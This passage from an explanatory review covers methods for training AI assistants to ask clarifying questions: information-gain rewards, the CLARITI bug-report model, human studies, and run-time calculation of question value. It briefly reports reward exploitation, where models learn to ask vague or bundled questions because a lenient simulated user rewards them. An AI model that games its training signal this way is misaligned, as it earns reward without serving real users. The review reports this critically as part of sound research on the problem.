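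The trained model asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more questions such as "What should be included in the background?" In an audit of the patient-trained model's conversations, 31 per cent of the simulated user's answers revealed at least two hidden details, although the user was told to give one at a time. The user volunteered only 1 per cent of the details it revealed, so these answers weren't simply the result of a talkative user. But the number of questions was fixed and long questions carried no penalty, so the model had an incentive to ask for more in each one.

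The trained models were worse at deciding when to stop asking. Requests had about 8.6 hidden details on average, and the models could ask up to twice as many questions as there were details. With a patient user, the model trained on patient users asked about 6.7 questions, and the one trained on impatient users asked about 3.8. Across both kinds of user, letting the models choose when to stop lowered recovery by 7 to 13 percentage points compared with having them ask one question per detail.

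This is unsurprising, because the training never rewarded a good decision to stop. The models asked a fixed number of questions unless the user ended the conversation, so they learned what to ask much better than when to ask it. The reward also included no penalty for asking questions, so any question that might recover another detail was worth asking by that standard. A user in a hurry might prefer the model that asked about four questions, but the user's hurry was not why that model stopped.

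### The test with real people

In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to recreate photographs using both the original model and the patient-trained model. Each person completed six rounds (456 in total), three with each model, in random order. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request, and answered up to 15 questions one at a time, stopping whenever they liked. The system then generated one image. Participants expected a bonus for close matches.

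| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity between the description and the full original | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity between the image and the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model roughly doubled both gains in similarity, as measured by another AI model. People also finished 18 per cent sooner, even though its questions were about 21 words longer and their answers about 17 words longer. The trained model generated about half as much text, including its hidden reasoning, so it was cheaper to run.

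The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions. No measure showed a significant advantage when they answered none or one, as one would expect if the benefit came from the conversation. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, which would explain why they answered fewer questions from the better model. The longer questions could also have tired them sooner, but the study didn't measure mental effort.

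The people decided when to stop, so the study doesn't show whether the model can make that decision. They also had the photograph in front of them throughout, whereas a traveller has no such picture of the ideal trip.

### Rewarding questions for information gain

A reward for a whole conversation gives credit to every question in it, including the useless ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reward each question separately. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to help AI agents that use software tools to serve customers of a simulated shop or airline. After each agent action, the small model reads the history and either asks the customer a question or stays silent.

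Calculating expected information gain exactly would mean considering every goal the customer might have and every possible answer. During training, however, the researchers know the true goal, G. They reward a question by how much the exchange raises the probability that the small model gives to G:

R = (1/L) · [log P(G | history, question, answer) − log P(G | history)],

where L is the length of G in tokens, the pieces of text a language model works with. Staying silent scores zero.

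In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers and pay any difference with a gift card. Asking whether the customer still wants the grey leather pair gets a "yes" that adds no information, and scores −0.05. Asking how the customer wants to pay gets the card number and scores 0.65, meaning the typical probability of each token in G almost doubles.

Like other measures of information gain, this reward does not account for how much a mistake would matter. A long card number can also affect the reward more than a shoe size because it contains more tokens, even if a wrong size would matter more to the customer.

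Deng and colleagues trained the small model only on shop tasks, then tested it with five agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The model asked an average of 1.2 questions per task. The agents' success rate rose from 22.8 to 24.2 per cent in the shop and from 24.5 to 29.9 per cent at the airline. The researchers report an overall rise from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, although the figures for the five agents average 27.0. When an untrained model with almost five times as many parameters asked the questions, it asked 2.6 per task and the agents' average success rate fell slightly, to 23.0 per cent.

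These gains amount to fewer than two extra shop tasks and three extra airline tasks per agent. One agent had little room to improve further, since it succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with the trained model's questions and only 18.0 per cent of the time when the customer stated everything at the start.

The design can also make a good question come too late. In one case, a customer asked for a cabin upgrade and gave a budget of $600. The agent bought the upgrade before the small model asked whether the budget covered the upgrade alone or the whole trip.

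### Rewarding relevant questions that users can answer

In software, people often can't answer a question even if the answer would help. Someone who reports a bug can share an error message but probably doesn't know the order in which the program's internal parts run. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, to ask relevant questions that users can answer.

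To find out which information was relevant, the researchers removed different kinds from bug reports and had an agent try to fix the bugs. Its success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. Information about the error was the best predictor of success, followed by details of how to implement the fix, though the differences between kinds were uncertain.

They then rewarded each set of questions with the average of four scores:

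- the share of questions that the report didn't already answer;
- the share that weren't generic or repetitive;
- the share that the full report could answer;
- the average importance of the information requested.

Scoring follows this order, and a set that scores too low at any stage gets no reward. Otherwise a model could score well on answerability by asking about things the user had already said.

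This reward leaves out whether the agent fixes the bug. Including that would have meant running a coding agent for up to 30 steps for every set of questions. The researchers measured success only after training, on 250 incomplete bug reports. The model asked all its questions before the agent started, and a simulated user answered them from the full report.

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
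|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, but it asked 41 per cent fewer questions. It did better mainly by asking about different subjects. About 26 per cent of its questions were about the error, compared with 10 per cent of GPT-5's. Its questions were no easier to answer, since the full report contained answers to only 37 per cent of them, the same share as for GPT-5.

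Without the answerability score, the model's questions helped the agent fix only 24.4 per cent of the bugs. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions distract the agent. But the share of answerable questions fell by only three percentage points in that version, which seems too little to explain the large drop in bugs fixed. Without the relevance score, the agent fixed 32.0 per cent.

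### Training compared with calculating at run time

An assistant can also calculate the value of each question during the conversation, as REVOIR does. This approach differs from training in how much computation it needs, how well it transfers to new tasks, and how easily it adapts to the user.

Run-time calculation takes a lot of computation for every request, while training takes a lot once. REVOIR simulates replies from five possible users to each of five questions. If it asks two questions and then acts, it does this three times, simulating 75 replies while the user waits. Pranav M R and colleagues used about 72,000 conversations of roughly eight questions each to train the patient version, or some 580,000 exchanges. REVOIR would simulate that many replies in about 8,000 requests. The comparison is rough because the exchanges differ in length and training also has to update the model,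 but for a widely used assistant, training would probably take less computation overall.

A model that calculates whether to ask can do so in a new domain without further training, provided it can think of what users there might want, but trained habits may not carry over. The best evidence that they can comes from Deng and colleagues, whose model was trained on shop tasks and also helped with airline tasks. Wu and colleagues trained a model on coding conversations and tested it on questions about a text. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But it also did so on 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10 per cent, so it had partly learned just to ask more often.

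REVOIR satisfied more preferences than a model fine-tuned to ask questions when researchers tested both on the same tasks. The test covered only one simulated kitchen, and the fine-tuned model was not trained with any of the methods described here.

**Question costs.** In the value-of-information formula, the question cost is a number that a developer or user can change at any time. A trained model has already absorbed whatever its reward implied about asking:

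| Study | What discouraged questions in training |
|---|---|
| Andukuri and colleagues | Only a limit of three questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | A direct answer won ties |
| Wu and colleagues | A penalty for the length of the conversation |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Only a limit of one question per hidden detail |
| Deng and colleagues | A useless question could score below zero, the score for staying silent |
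| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Lower scores for redundant, generic, unanswerable or less relevant questions |

Only the length penalty comes close to accounting for the user's time, and it was the same for everyone. With a tie-break, asking is better even if it satisfies only one more simulated user in a hundred. A developer could instead give each training request its own penalty for asking a question, state it in the request, and subtract it from the reward, so the model learns to ask less when the penalty is high. Models can already respond to such information to some extent, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when Pu and colleagues told it how busy the user was.

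**Pleasing a simulated user.** Training rewards whatever works on the simulated user, even if it wouldn't work on a person. Deng and colleagues first used a cooperative simulated user, who responded to "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of the goal. The model learned to keep asking such vague questions. The researchers then trained it with a stricter user, who answered them with "No, that's all."

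Less obvious habits are harder to detect. When Andukuri and colleagues tested their model with two other simulated users, its best win rate fell from 72 per cent to 65 per cent with one and 62 per cent with the other. They recommend training with several simulated users. Zhang and colleagues used different simulated users for training and testing, which makes it harder for a model to score well by exploiting the quirks of one. Testing with real people is the strongest check, but only Wu and colleagues and Pranav M R and colleagues did this.

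Run-time calculation also relies on a language model's predictions of how users will reply, so it can choose a bad question when those predictions are wrong. But it doesn't learn to exploit those errors over thousands of training conversations, and a developer can replace the simulated user without retraining the assistant.

Some methods combine the two approaches or avoid both. *CLAIM* (2026) calculates the information gain of several candidate questions by sampling answers before and after clarification, then uses the best questions as training data. The heavy computation therefore happens before anyone uses the assistant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to report its uncertainty at every step. This is simple to add, but it too leaves out the stakes.

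A developer could also train an assistant to choose a question and have it calculate whether to ask it. The assistant would then have to evaluate one good question instead of five, and could account for how much a question would burden the current user. This would address the trained models' main weakness, poor judgment about when to stop asking, but only if the assistant estimated what the user wants accurately enough.
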